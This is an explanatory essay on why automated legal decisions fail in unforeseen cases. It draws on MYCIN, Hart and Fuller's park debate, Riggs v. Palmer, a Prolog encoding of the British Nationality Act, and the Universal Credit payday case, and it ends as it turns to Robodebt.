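# Why automated legal decisions fail in new situations, and what is lost when no judge can depart from the rule

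## What makes an automated legal decision brittle?

Automated legal decision-making is the use of computer programs to settle questions of legal right, or to help an official or a judge settle them. Such questions include whether an unemployed person keeps a benefit and whether a defendant goes home before trial. Governments like these programs because they are cheap, quick and uniform. Two people with the same facts get the same answer, which is not guaranteed when officials decide.

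A program is brittle when it performs well on the cases its makers built it for but fails sharply, without warning, on people whose facts differ from those cases. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, applied the word to programs that were hard to extend beyond their designers' original scope and that "usually don't recognize their own limitations". In law, the missing warning probably does more harm than the narrow scope. If the program stopped and asked for help, the decision would only be delayed, but when a wrong refusal arrives in the standard letter, the person who receives it has no reason to suspect that anything unusual happened.

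### Three uses of automation

In some systems the software itself produces the decision. These systems usually handle benefits, tax and fines, because there are many cases and the rules mostly depend on numbers and dates. Australian law, for example, allows computer programs to make social security decisions and treats the results as decisions of the department's head. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the country's federal complaints body, describes how this worked for job seekers who repeatedly missed compulsory appointments or job searches. An official judged whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the computer cancelled the payment at once.

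Automation also increases the scale of an error. A garnishee order requires a third party, such as a bank, to hand over a debtor's money. Revenue NSW, the New South Wales state revenue agency, issued 6,905 of these orders in 2010–11 and 1,517,748 in 2017–18, when it was using an automated system. IDM's *NSW Automated Debt Recovery System Failed Legal Standards* reports that the state's ombudsman found the agency's use of the system contrary to law until March 2019.

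Other programs only advise. A risk assessment tool, for example, is a scoring formula that estimates how likely a person is to be arrested or to reoffend. A judge deciding on bail, sentence or parole reads the score and may override it, which means departing from what the system recommends.

Most recently, language models have been used to draft or propose rulings. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes argued only on documents. The association trained it on past construction awards (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The parties check the program's interpretation of their submissions, the program drafts a recommended award, and a human arbitrator revises the draft where necessary and issues the final award.

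Courts have been more cautious. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work, mostly for research, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Only two judges (1.8%) used one to draft documents such as orders and opinions, and two selected "make decisions". These figures are a year old and come from the fifth of sampled judges who chose to answer, so they give a rough picture at best.

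Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines in 2026 after a judge's decision turned out to cite fake case law. Judges there may use generative AI to correct or translate text they have written themselves, but not to weigh evidence, determine an outcome or draft reasons (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*). In South Africa, Justice Ingrid Opperman found 11 discrepancies in an acting judge's ruling on two children's schooling, including a case that does not exist. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but made no finding that the judge had used it. She reasoned that if a machine had been the true decision-maker, the ruling would have breached the constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court (Milo, 2026, *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*).

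### One applicant, two programs

Programmers can build any of these systems in two basic ways. They can write the law as explicit program steps, which produces an encoded rule that gives the same output whenever the facts meet its stated conditions. Or they can use a learning program to fit a formula to a large set of examples, which produces a learned model. *The Automation of Legal Reasoning* (Alderucci, 2020) illustrates the difference with junk email. A programmer can specify the features that mark a message as spam, or can supply messages that people have already sorted and have the software find the pattern. Risk scores are usually learned models, and so are language models, on a much larger scale.

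An invented example shows what encoded rules and fitted scores have in common. A town gives a heating grant to poor households. Its encoded rule awards the grant if yearly income is below 20,000 and refuses it otherwise. In the town next door, an engineer has fitted a score to 5,000 old applications that clerks decided by hand. The score uses income, age and household size to estimate the probability that the clerks would have approved an application. That town pays anyone who scores above 50%.

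The next applicant is in a situation nobody foresaw. She lives alone and earns 9,000 a year. In March her house burned down, and her insurer paid her 30,000, all of which she owes to a builder. The form has a single box for money received during the year, so she writes 39,000. The encoded rule compares 39,000 with 20,000 and returns "refuse". The learned model returns 3%, the same as it would for a well-paid dentist, because nearly everyone with that figure in the old files had a comfortable salary and the clerks refused them. Neither output includes any sign of uncertainty.

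Engineers do build checks that compare each new file with the old ones and send the unusual ones to a person. These checks help with some cases, but they would probably miss this one. Her income of 39,000 and household of one are both ordinary, and the form has no box for the fire that makes her case new.

The two systems differ more in how they are repaired than in how they fail. Anyone who can read the encoded rule can find the faulty line and change it to exclude insurance money, although no list of such amendments is ever complete. The learned model has no such line, so to correct it an engineer needs old files from people whose houses burned down, and there may be none. But a learned model can handle combinations of facts that nobody wrote a rule for, if they resemble cases in the files it learned from.

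Statisticians call it distribution shift when people use a model on cases that differ as a group from the ones it learned from. Suppose wages and prices double. A household with an income of 25,000 could once pay for its own heating and is now poor, but the model still scores that income as before. Moving the model to another country, or to a different kind of applicant, can have the same effect. An encoded threshold also goes out of date, but at least a legislator can see the number.

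### MYCIN and common sense

McCarthy's own example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It ran on several hundred small rules, each with a pattern and an action. When the pattern matched the facts the physician had typed in, the program carried out the action. McCarthy reports that, within its field, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

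For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before that. As McCarthy explains in the part of the lecture headed *Common Sense Knowledge*, cholera damages the intestines and causes a loss of fluids that is likely to be fatal while the drug is still working. MYCIN could not relate the drug's action to the loss of fluids. It had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death, and it did not predict what a treatment would do to a patient.

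When a physician entered a bacterium that MYCIN's makers had never listed, the program displayed "unrecognized response". But it could not detect when a physician entered a listed term in a situation where the standard answer was useless. The same limitation harmed the woman with the burned house, because every box on her form held a valid entry.

In *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of his lecture, McCarthy said that the physician using MYCIN was there to supply the common sense, and he left open whether the program needed any of its own. He also gave an example from law. A customer orders a bird cage, the builder leaves off the top, and the customer refuses to pay. A judge will side with the customer, even though nobody mentioned a top. If the builder does put a top on and the customer objects that the bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, unless the customer had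 said that the bird could not fly. People settle such points from ordinary knowledge of birds and of what is too obvious to mention.

In *How Much of Commonsense and Legal Reasoning Is Formalizable?*, Franklin still counted fully automated legal decision-making as a failed ambition in 2012, largely because programmers could not write everyday knowledge down in logical form. Language models avoided this problem by learning from text, and any leading model today would tell a doctor to replace a cholera patient's fluids. But they still fail without warning, for example by citing fake cases that look real until somebody looks them up. One judge in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues described a law clerk who asked an AI tool for a legal memo out of curiosity. The memo cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake.

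### Measuring a score

For tools that return a probability, researchers mostly report two measures, and a tool can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a tool scores 100 people as they leave prison. It gives 50 a 20% risk of reoffending and the other 50 a 60% risk. Two years later, 10 people in the low-risk group and 30 in the high-risk group have reoffended.

A tool is calibrated when its predicted frequencies match the actual ones. This tool is perfectly calibrated, since 10 out of 50 is 20% and 30 out of 50 is 60%.

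The AUC ("area under the curve", after the graph used to compute it) measures ranking, as the chance that a person who reoffends had a higher score than a person who does not. Here 40 people reoffended and 60 did not, which makes 40 × 60 = 2,400 possible pairs. The reoffender had the higher score in 1,200 pairs (30 × 40) and the lower score in 200 (10 × 20). The other 1,000 pairs are ties, which count half. The AUC is therefore (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

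A tool that gave all 100 people a 40% risk would also be perfectly calibrated, because 40 of them reoffended. Its AUC would be 0.5, and it would not help anyone choose between them.

Under distribution shift, we should expect the opposite failure. Suppose the original tool is used in a city where people reoffend half as often, so that only 5 of the 50 low-scored people and 15 of the 50 high-scored people reoffend. The AUC falls only from 0.71 to 0.66, and an agency that checked nothing else might be satisfied. But the tool still gives risks of 20% and 60%, so its output doesn't show that the true rates are now 10% and 30%. A judge who detains everyone above 50% would hold 50 people, 35 of whom would not have reoffended, compared with 20 in the first city.

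### Rules, standards and departures

In legal theory, a rule fixes the outcome by stated facts, as a speed limit does, while a standard names a value that somebody must apply, such as reasonable care. Rules are far easier to encode. An exception is a decision not to apply a rule to a case that its words cover. Many exceptions rest on equity, the old name for correcting a general law in a particular case where applying it would defeat its purpose or be unjust. The heating grant exists to keep poor people warm, and refusing it to a woman who has 9,000 a year and whose house has burned down does nothing for that purpose, so the town clerk might have made an exception for her.

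A clerk who sees this still needs the authority to act on it. Discretion is authority to choose among outcomes the rules leave open, or to depart from the usual one, and a legislature can grant it with a single word. Until April 2022, the Australian statute required the department's head to reduce or cancel the payment of a job seeker who had persistently failed to meet the requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the statute's "must" to "may", and from then on an official also had to consider whether the penalty suited the person's circumstances. The bill's explanatory memorandum gave the example of somebody who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

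After Parliament amended the law to create a discretion, nobody changed the software. It kept working as written, cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse, and officials did not consider whether to use the new discretion either. By July 2024, when the department paused these cancellations, 964 people had lost their payments in this way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. The department explained that it had planned no changes because it had understood the amendment to reflect existing practice. In December 2025 the government announced money for safeguards and compensation, according to the employment department's notice *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (DEWR, 2025).

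Lawyers disagree about how much freedom a judge should have to depart from the rule. Formalists hold that judges decide by the stated law whatever the result, while realists hold that they also weigh justice, policy and circumstances. Coan and Surden (2025) point out that formalists since Jeremy Bentham have hoped to make law clearer, more predictable and less dependent on the judge's subjectivity. The apparent neutrality of a language model's legal analysis revives that hope, and an experiment gives it some support. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that earlier researchers had put to 31 US federal judges, and found that precedent strongly affected the model's decisions.

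A formalist could welcome that result. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), their own summary of the work, Posner and Saran conclude instead that AI should support human judgment, because it cannot replicate part of what judges do. They tested a model that is now several generations old, so this claim needs checking against newer evidence. This leaves open how encoded rules and learned models fail when the time, place or people change, and whether anyone can reproduce in a machine the human ability to make exceptions.

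## Why can no set of written rules foresee every case?

There is an old argument that no drafter, however careful, can foresee every case. The town refused the heating grant to the woman whose house burned because its rule counted insurance money as income. A more careful drafter would have excluded insurance money, but might still have missed a student loan or a collection that neighbours took up for a funeral.

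In the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct. The legislator therefore settles for what holds in most cases, knowing that it will be wrong in some. Aristotle attributed these errors to the subject matter rather than to the legislator or the law, since human affairs vary too much for one statement to fit them all. When the general wording fits a case badly, he thought it right to decide the case as the legislator would have if present and aware of the facts. He called this correction equity and compared it to the lead ruler that builders used on the island of Lesbos, which bent to follow the shape of the stone.

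A person can accept that general laws will sometimes give wrong results and still deny that judges should correct them. Most of the later dispute is about such corrections.

### Vehicles in the park

The best-known modern example is a rule against taking vehicles into a public park, which the Oxford legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. The rule plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. A legal system can't do without general words. Nobody can give separate directions to every individual, Hart explained in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, so the law mostly has to refer to classes of people, acts and things.

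Logic does not settle the debatable cases. If roller skates are vehicles, a ban on vehicles applies to them, but people disagree about whether they are vehicles. Somebody has to decide, and take responsibility for the decision. One could instead grade how well each thing fits the word "vehicle", with 1 for a car, 0.5 for a motorcycle and 0.1 for roller skates. Franklin finds this of little use, because what matters is usually the reason for the ban. If the town wanted to prevent injuries, the fact that roller skates are fairly harmless matters more than their score.

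The American legal theorist Lon Fuller disputed Hart's view that a rule's core cases, at least, are clear from its words alone. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined local patriots who wanted to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. On Fuller's account, an ordinary car is an easy case only because we consider the rule's purpose without noticing, and can see that any likely purpose, whether quiet or safety, would exclude the car.

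Fuller added an example from a railway station, where a statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping. The police arrest a passenger who is sitting upright and snoring at 3 a.m. while he waits for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. A program that tested only for sleep would fine the passenger and release the man with the blanket. Fuller asked whether a judge who did the reverse would be unfaithful to the law, and clearly thought not.

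Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) reviewed the exchange fifty years later and found the station the better example. A truck fixed to a pedestal may have stopped being a vehicle, in which case the rule and good sense do not conflict. They do conflict in the station, because the passenger was in fact asleep. Schauer also thought that Fuller had misunderstood his own example. Nobody would cite the ban on vehicles against a bed of poppies, and the truck is a problem only because the word "vehicle" has a meaning independent of this rule's purpose. Hart conceded in 1983 that a legal system could fix the core of a rule by its purpose, but not that every legal system must.

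Schauer separates several problems that lawyers often lump together. Vagueness is uncertainty we can foresee. Anyone who writes a rule requiring headlights after dark knows there will be arguments about dusk. Open texture, a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, is the possibility that even a precise word will turn vague when something unexpected happens. J. L. Austin's example was a goldfinch that meets every known test for one and then explodes. The station example shows a third problem, in which the language is clear but the result is foolish.

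A programmer writing the code will notice a vague term and can have the program leave it for a person to judge. But a clear term can also give a foolish result in some future case, and nothing in the code shows where that will happen.

### The murdering heir

Courts have faced the same conflict with more at stake. In 1880 Francis Palmer, a New York farmer, made a will that left small sums to his two daughters and most of his property to his grandson Elmer. Two years later Elmer, who was 16 and feared that his grandfather would change the will, poisoned him. New York's statutes listed the ways a person could revoke a will, and murder by the heir was not among them. The daughters sued, lost, and appealed to the state's highest court.

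In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), Judge Earl admitted for the majority that the statutes, read literally, gave the property to the murderer, but he thought it inconceivable that the legislators had intended this. He cited Aristotle's definition of equity and proposed a test much like Aristotle's. A judge should imagine the lawmaker present, ask him whether he meant to include this case, and give the answer that an upright and reasonable man would have given. Earl also argued, without relying on the legislators' intentions, that old maxims of the common law, such as the one that nobody may profit from his own wrong, limit every statute even if the legislature never mentions them.

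Judge Gray dissented. He wrote that he would readily have agreed if the question had been one of conscience, but the court was bound by "rigid rules of law". The legislature had laid down exactly how people make and revoke wills, and the courts could not add another way. He cited an 1820 Kentucky case in which somebody had snatched a will away to stop its maker from destroying it. The court upheld the will because the maker had not carried out any of the acts the statute required for revocation. Gray also objected that the majority was adding to Elmer's punishment. Earl replied that the decision took nothing from Elmer and only stopped him from acquiring something by his crime.

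The two judges agreed on what the words of the New York statutes meant. A program that encoded those statutes would have given Elmer the farm, and Gray would have had to accept that result as correct.

Most American courts at first rejected the decision as judicial overreach, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' page on *Riggs v. Palmer*, though lawyers now treat the case as a landmark. The page also reports that William Meyer, who wrote a 2024 book on the case, suggested the majority acted out of moral outrage because Elmer had served only four years. Schauer points to numerous decisions in which courts let people inherit even though they were in some way responsible for the death.

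### Why follow a rule that gives a bad result?

Schauer explains why a sensible person might side with Gray. In his account, a rule is an entrenched generalisation. The town wants a quiet, safe park, and generalises that vehicles are noisy and dangerous. The generalisation is over-inclusive because it covers the memorial truck, which is neither, and under-inclusive because it does not cover a galloping horse or a brass band. "Entrenched" means that officials follow the rule even when doing so does not serve its purpose in the case before them. If they set the rule aside whenever it conflicted with its purpose, they would be deciding by the purpose, and the rule would make no difference.

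Any rule that constrains decisions will sometimes give a worse result than ideal judgment would. Schauer (1988) argued in *Formalism* that a rule's language can restrict the person who decides, and sometimes should. One benefit is predictability. In a later article, he describes a driver taking the family to a picnic in a pickup truck, who reads the sign at the park gate and turns round without needing a judge to decide whether pickup trucks are allowed.

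Equal treatment is another common reason, but it means treating the woman whose house burned the same as a well-paid dentist, despite their different circumstances.

The strongest reason for holding officials to a rule is distrust of the people who would make the exceptions. Suppose a rule gives a bad result in 20 cases out of 1,000, and a town lets its clerks depart from it when they see good reason. The clerks correct 15 of the 20 bad results, but they also depart from the rule in 40 cases where it was right, so bad results rise from 20 to 45. If they had made fewer than 15 mistaken departures, discretion would have produced fewer bad results than the rule. The case for rules therefore depends on how good the decision-makers are, and it can't be settled for every court and office at once. The count also treats wrongly paying a grant as no better or worse than wrongly refusing one, and a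 person left without heating by a refusal might disagree.

In *The Concept of Law*, Hart went further than Fuller's argument required, holding that legal rules are always subject to exceptions that nobody can list in advance, as if each rule ended with an open "unless". According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (Bix, 1991), Hart even counted open texture as an advantage, since it lets people apply rules reasonably to situations that rule-makers could not foresee. Schauer replies that the open "unless" is a habit of common-law judges, who may revise a judge-made rule as they apply it. A legal system can also keep its rules closed to unlisted exceptions and accept some bad results so that judges, bureaucrats and police officers cannot rewrite the rules. The US Supreme Court did this when it enforced a filing deadline of "prior to December 31", despite the argument that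 Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st.

### A citizenship law in Prolog

A programmer who encodes a statute has to write down its exceptions. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) reports that Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into logic in two months in the summer of 1983, without expert legal help. The group at Imperial College London ran about 150 of the resulting rules on a small computer and estimated that the complete Act came to about 500.

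They used Prolog, a programming language whose statements have the form "A if B and C". In simplified form, the Act's opening rule looks like this:

```
x is a British citizen
   if x was born in the UK on or after 1 January 1983
   and z is a parent of x
   and z was a citizen or settled in the UK at the birth
```

The program works backwards from the conclusion. To show that Peter is a citizen, it tries to prove each condition and prompts the user for any missing facts, such as when Peter was born, who his father is, and where his father was born. The simplest way to handle vague terms is to give a qualified answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

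The programmers wrote exceptions as conditions that begin with "not". For instance, section 11 of the Act made certain existing citizens of the UK and Colonies British citizens, but a subsection excluded some of them. The programmers wrote a separate rule defining whom the subsection excludes, and added "not [x is excluded]" to the main rule. The program treats this condition as true when it has tried every way of proving the statement in brackets and failed. That is safe only if whatever the program cannot prove is false.

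Logicians call a rule defeasible when its conclusion stands until somebody shows that an exception applies. A new fact can therefore remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a citizen or settled parent unless somebody shows the contrary. Suppose a program finds no qualifying parent because nobody knows who the parents are, and takes this as proof that neither qualifies. It would then refuse the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of what Parliament wanted. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by letting the program rule out a qualifying parent only after the user had identified both a father and a mother.

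Their work also exposed a case that the Act made no provision for. If the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the child loses citizenship under the logic. The drafters seem not to have thought of this.

The program had gaps of its own. One of its rules defined a parent as a mother or a father, which must have looked complete in 1983. Since 2009, British law has allowed some children to have a mother, a second female parent and no legal father. If only the second parent is British or settled, the old program would find no qualifying parent and answer no. One more line would fix this, but nobody had a reason to write it in 1983. The programmers stressed that they were applying rules mechanically and had not taken on the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning.

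### Exceptions to exceptions

It is tempting to think that a long enough list of exceptions would finish the job. Here is an inheritance rule with two of them, one of which deals with Elmer Palmer:

```
x inherits from y
   if x is y's heir by will or by law
   and not [x became the heir by fraud]
   and not [x is criminally responsible for y's death]
```

New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014) summarises a real case that the program decides wrongly. A man named Brandon was criminally responsible for the death of his mother-in-law. His wife, Deanna, then died too, and the mother-in-law's estate would have reached him through her. If we enter Brandon as x and Deanna as y, neither exception applies, because the person he killed was not Deanna. The program therefore lets him inherit, whereas the court relied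 on the principle in *Riggs* to rule that he could not.

The programmer can add a line about property that came from a person the heir had killed, but would still have to decide how the program should treat a house that the wife had bought partly with her own savings, or a fortune that reached the killer forty years later. Another New York court had to consider whether the *Riggs* principle also disinherits the killer's own heirs when the victim's will names them, in an opinion by Judge Ciparick.

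The exception can also cover too much. In many places a woman whose careless driving kills her husband is criminally responsible for his death, and few people would want her to lose the family home for it. So the exception needs its own exception for unintended deaths, and whoever writes it must then decide whether it covers drunk drivers.

An exception to a rule will need exceptions of its own, because it is also a generalisation about a class of cases. Like the rule it corrects, it will cover some cases it should not and miss others that it should cover, so Aristotle's argument applies to it too.

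Computing power does not help either. Thirty yes-or-no questions have 2<sup>30</sup> possible sets of answers, a little over a billion, and a computer could easily store a considered decision for each. But the table could not account for a thirty-first fact that made a case unusual. *Fundamental Limits on Automation of Legal Reasoning*, a short online note, makes this point about a coded version of the park rule. The programmer provides for two inputs, whether the thing is a vehicle and whether it is in the park. When an ambulance arrives, the user has nowhere to enter that it is one, just as the heating-grant form had no box for a fire. Benefits agencies have met the same problem on a far larger scale.

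A drafter can end the list with a catch-all, such as "unless this would defeat the purpose of the law". That covers every case, but it is a standard, and this kind of program can only leave the user to decide whether it is met, as it does with good character.

### Judging without a list

Nobody can write a set of rules that gives an acceptable answer to every case in ordinary life, because new kinds of fact keep appearing. This is not a theorem, but centuries of litigation support it. The claim is limited to acceptable answers, since a rule such as "refuse everyone" gives an answer to every case. It also excludes closed worlds such as noughts and crosses, where a short list of rules settles every position.

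The lack of a complete list of conditions does not by itself rule out a machine that judges well, since people can handle unforeseen cases without one. Judge Earl had no such list. Franklin gives the example of telling somebody to carry an umbrella if it is raining. The instruction assumes that the listener is about to go outside, is not a baby, can afford an umbrella, and endless other conditions. Nobody has these in mind when speaking. People work one out when a question calls for it, and they do so with finite brains.

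A learned model is also a program, and therefore a finite set of written instructions, but those instructions are arithmetic on fitted numbers, and none of them mentions heirs or vehicles. Aristotle's argument is about general statements that sort cases into types. *Fundamental Limits on Automation of Legal Reasoning* accordingly restricts its claim to rule-based systems and allows that machine-learning tools may escape the same limits. The fitted heating-grant score did no better than the encoded rule, but that was one invented case. Only experiments can show how well such models recognise exceptions, or whether training makes them better at it.

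Judge Gray's objection would still apply even if those experiments gave a perfect result. He denied that a court had the authority to act on conscience, though he did not doubt that it favoured the daughters.

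## What happens when a benefits rule is run as computer code?

A programmer who turns a law into code has to settle questions that the legislature left open, even when the law is a single number. In 2013 four American academics showed this with a speed limit. Woodrow Hartzog was a law professor, and Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti and John Nelson taught at the military academy at West Point. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), they called their paper *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

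Researchers recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute and gave 52 programmers the readings and the speed limits along the route. Each programmer worked alone and had two weeks to write a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. The researchers asked one group to implement "the letter of the law" and another to implement its intent. A third group worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

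Third-year computer science students wrote programs that issued tickets for the same hour of driving. The results ranged from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre reported in *Strict-ish liability?*. Some students, particularly in the letter-of-the-law group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

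Suppose the car's computer takes a reading every second, and the driver does 67 miles an hour in a 65 zone for three minutes. A program that counts each reading as an offence issues 180 tickets. If it counts an unbroken stretch of speeding as one offence, it issues one, and if it allows a tolerance of five miles an hour, it issues none. All three are defensible interpretations of the speed limit. Police officers rarely have to choose between them, because a speed gun measures a car's speed once and most officers ignore the first few miles an hour over the limit. Some tolerance is reasonable, because on hilly stretches the test car went over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it.

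Hartzog told Ars Technica that with automated enforcement, people have to make all the decisions before the system runs, so they have to predict the circumstances. The academics recommended that the legislature or the police write a specification and test the software thoroughly, so that the choices are not left to the programmer.

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that legislatures wrote many laws on the unspoken assumption that officials would be lenient and would miss most violations. They propose that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement, such as detection, should deliberately keep some human inefficiency at another, such as the decision to punish. Drivers might reasonably resent this, since officers' leniency can depend on who is driving. A legislature could also write the tolerance into the code. Many red-light cameras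 already have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which allows for hills and slow brakes but would not help a driver who was speeding to a hospital.

The students had no legal training, but *Cod(e)ifying The Law* (2022) describes an experiment in which experts in law and in computer science each built a tool to advise ordinary people on whether a statute applied to them. The preliminary results still showed considerable variation in how the experts understood the task.

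*The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that programmers put wrong rules into American public benefits systems, mostly through error or inattention. The systems then cut or ended people's benefits without explanation, and many kept no record of how they had reached their decisions, which made the decisions hard to challenge. Better programmers could have prevented those failures, but in Britain a program followed the regulations correctly and the result was still unlawful.

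### Two wages in one month

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. A computer calculates each award monthly, using assessment periods that start from the date of the person's claim. Somebody who claims on the 15th is assessed from the 15th of each month to the 14th of the next. Employers report wages to the tax authority, which passes the figures to the Department for Work and Pensions, and the program adds up whatever the person was paid in that period.

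The award falls as earnings rise. A parent, or a person whose health limits their work, can first earn a set amount, called the work allowance, without losing any of the award. At the time of the court case described below, the award fell by 63p for every pound earned above that allowance.

The Court of Appeal, in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), considered how this affected four single mothers. One of them, Danielle Johnson, had found a job as a school dinner lady. She earned £472 a month and was paid on the last working day. She applied for Universal Credit on 31 August 2017 because staff at the Jobcentre, the local benefits office, told her to complete the form there and then. From then on, her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next.

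In 2018, 30 June was a Saturday, so anyone with Johnson's payday received their June wage on Friday the 29th. The assessment period from 31 May to 29 June therefore contained both the May and June wages, and the period from 30 June to 30 July contained no wage. The table below uses Johnson's wage, a maximum award of £950 (roughly hers), and the £192 allowance that the court recorded for that time.

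| Wages in the period | Earnings | Earnings above £192 | Reduction (63%) | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | £472 | £280 | £176.40 | £773.60 |
| Two | £944 | £752 | £473.76 | £476.24 |
| None | £0 | £0 | £0 | £950.00 |

Two months with one payday each would bring in £1,547.20 of benefit. A month with two paydays and a month with none would bring in £1,426.24, which is £120.96 less for the same work at the same pay. The difference is 63% of the £192 allowance, which a person with no earnings in a period cannot use or carry over. Johnson's actual awards were close to these figures, at about £750, £480 and just over £900.

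Someone with Johnson's dates had four empty periods in 2018, and so would have lost about £484 over the year. Johnson put her loss at £500 and told the court she needed the money to meet her daughter's basic needs.

The swings in payments also harmed claimants. Claire Woods, who worked for a county council, received £64.91 for a month in which two of her wages were counted and £1,281.19 for a month in which none were. She was reluctant to accept a promotion because two of the higher wages in one period would have left her with no award. She also wanted to become an occupational therapist, which required experience in the NHS, but the NHS pays on the last working day of the month. She took a secretarial job at a livestock auction instead. Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and relied on a food bank.

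None of them could change the dates. Woods closed her claim to start a new one, then found that the department treats a new claim made within six months as a continuation of the old one. Barrett and Katie Stewart, another of the mothers, asked their employers for a different payday, but the employers refused to run a separate payroll for a few people. Woods's sister, whose periods ran from the 15th to the 14th, never had the problem.

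The department may not have foreseen any of this. One of its witnesses said that pay could not move between periods as long as employers reported the contracted payday, even when they paid a day or two early. The tax authority's guidance told employers to report this way, and the designers had in effect relied on them to do so, but not all did. If they had, people contracted to be paid on the last day of the month would have had no difficulty, though those contracted to be paid on the last working day might still have had some.

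### The cost of changing the calculator

The lower court had found a way to help the four women without striking down any of the regulations. It interpreted the requirement that earnings be "based on" the amounts received in a period as allowing an adjustment when a wage plainly belonged to another month. Lady Justice Rose, writing for the Court of Appeal, rejected that interpretation with some reluctance. It would have raised the same question about every sales bonus and every builder paid in a lump sum, and officials would have had to decide each case individually. The regulations existed so that a computer could do the calculation, and she thought it legitimate to consider that purpose when interpreting them.

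The need for automation helped determine what the law meant, and pushed towards the harsher meaning. The lower court's interpretation would have been easier to accept if clerks had been calculating the awards by hand.

The women also argued that it was irrational of the minister not to make an exception for them in the regulations. This is very hard to prove in English courts. A claimant has to show that the decision was outside the range open to a reasonable minister, and hardship to some people is not enough to make a rule irrational. Any workable rule will handle some cases badly, as Schauer argued with the example of the park, and Lord Justice Underhill accepted that this was true of Universal Credit.

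The department relied heavily on automation. It had spent £1.3 billion on the computer system and expected to spend another £1 billion. One official said that allowing assessment periods to change would require a complete rebuild costing at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. Another put the minimum cost of a new calculator at about £7.35 million, not counting savings lost through delay. Correcting awards by hand would take staff about an hour and a half per claimant, and each correction would last only until the claimant changed jobs. The number of people affected was uncertain but may have been 85,000, in which case one round of corrections would take about 127,500 hours.

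Rose did not accept that the only choices were to rebuild the system or return to manual calculation. The dates of the problem were known years ahead, even at Easter, so she saw no reason why the program could not detect two similar wages around the end of a period and move the second one. The regulations already contained many exceptions, some of which favoured the department, such as a rule that assumes savings above a certain level produce an income. Officials had added several of them after the scheme began, and the computer had been able to apply them. In 2012, officials had also told the minister that the system might be able to flag large changes in earnings for investigation. The court found no evidence that a minister had been told about the payday problem and had decided to accept it.

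The department also asked where the exceptions would stop. A builder paid once for four months' work, for example, also loses the allowance in the months without pay. Rose replied that the difficulty of helping people with truly irregular incomes did not justify refusing to help people on a steady monthly salary, for whom an exception would be easy to define. She also noted that the scheme was meant to encourage work, but several of the women said they would have managed more easily without a job.

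All three judges found the refusal irrational. The court left the choice of solution to the department, and Underhill stressed that the decision did not affect the lawfulness of Universal Credit in general.

Three days later a minister told the House of Commons that the government would not appeal (UK Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2020). In October the department told Parliament that it had laid regulations that let it move a monthly wage to a different assessment period. This was four months after the judgment, which suggests the obstacle was smaller than the witnesses had claimed, although the regulations do not show how much of the work then fell to staff.

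The change did less for people who had already lost money. When an opposition member asked about compensation in the UK Parliament in December 2020, the reply was that the department would reallocate earnings in future cases. At least one person did better by appealing. In the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), the judge set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful and sent them back to the department to decide again.

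### Averaging a year's income

Universal Credit went wrong because the program counted income strictly by the month it was received, while Australia's Robodebt scheme did so because it averaged income over a whole year.

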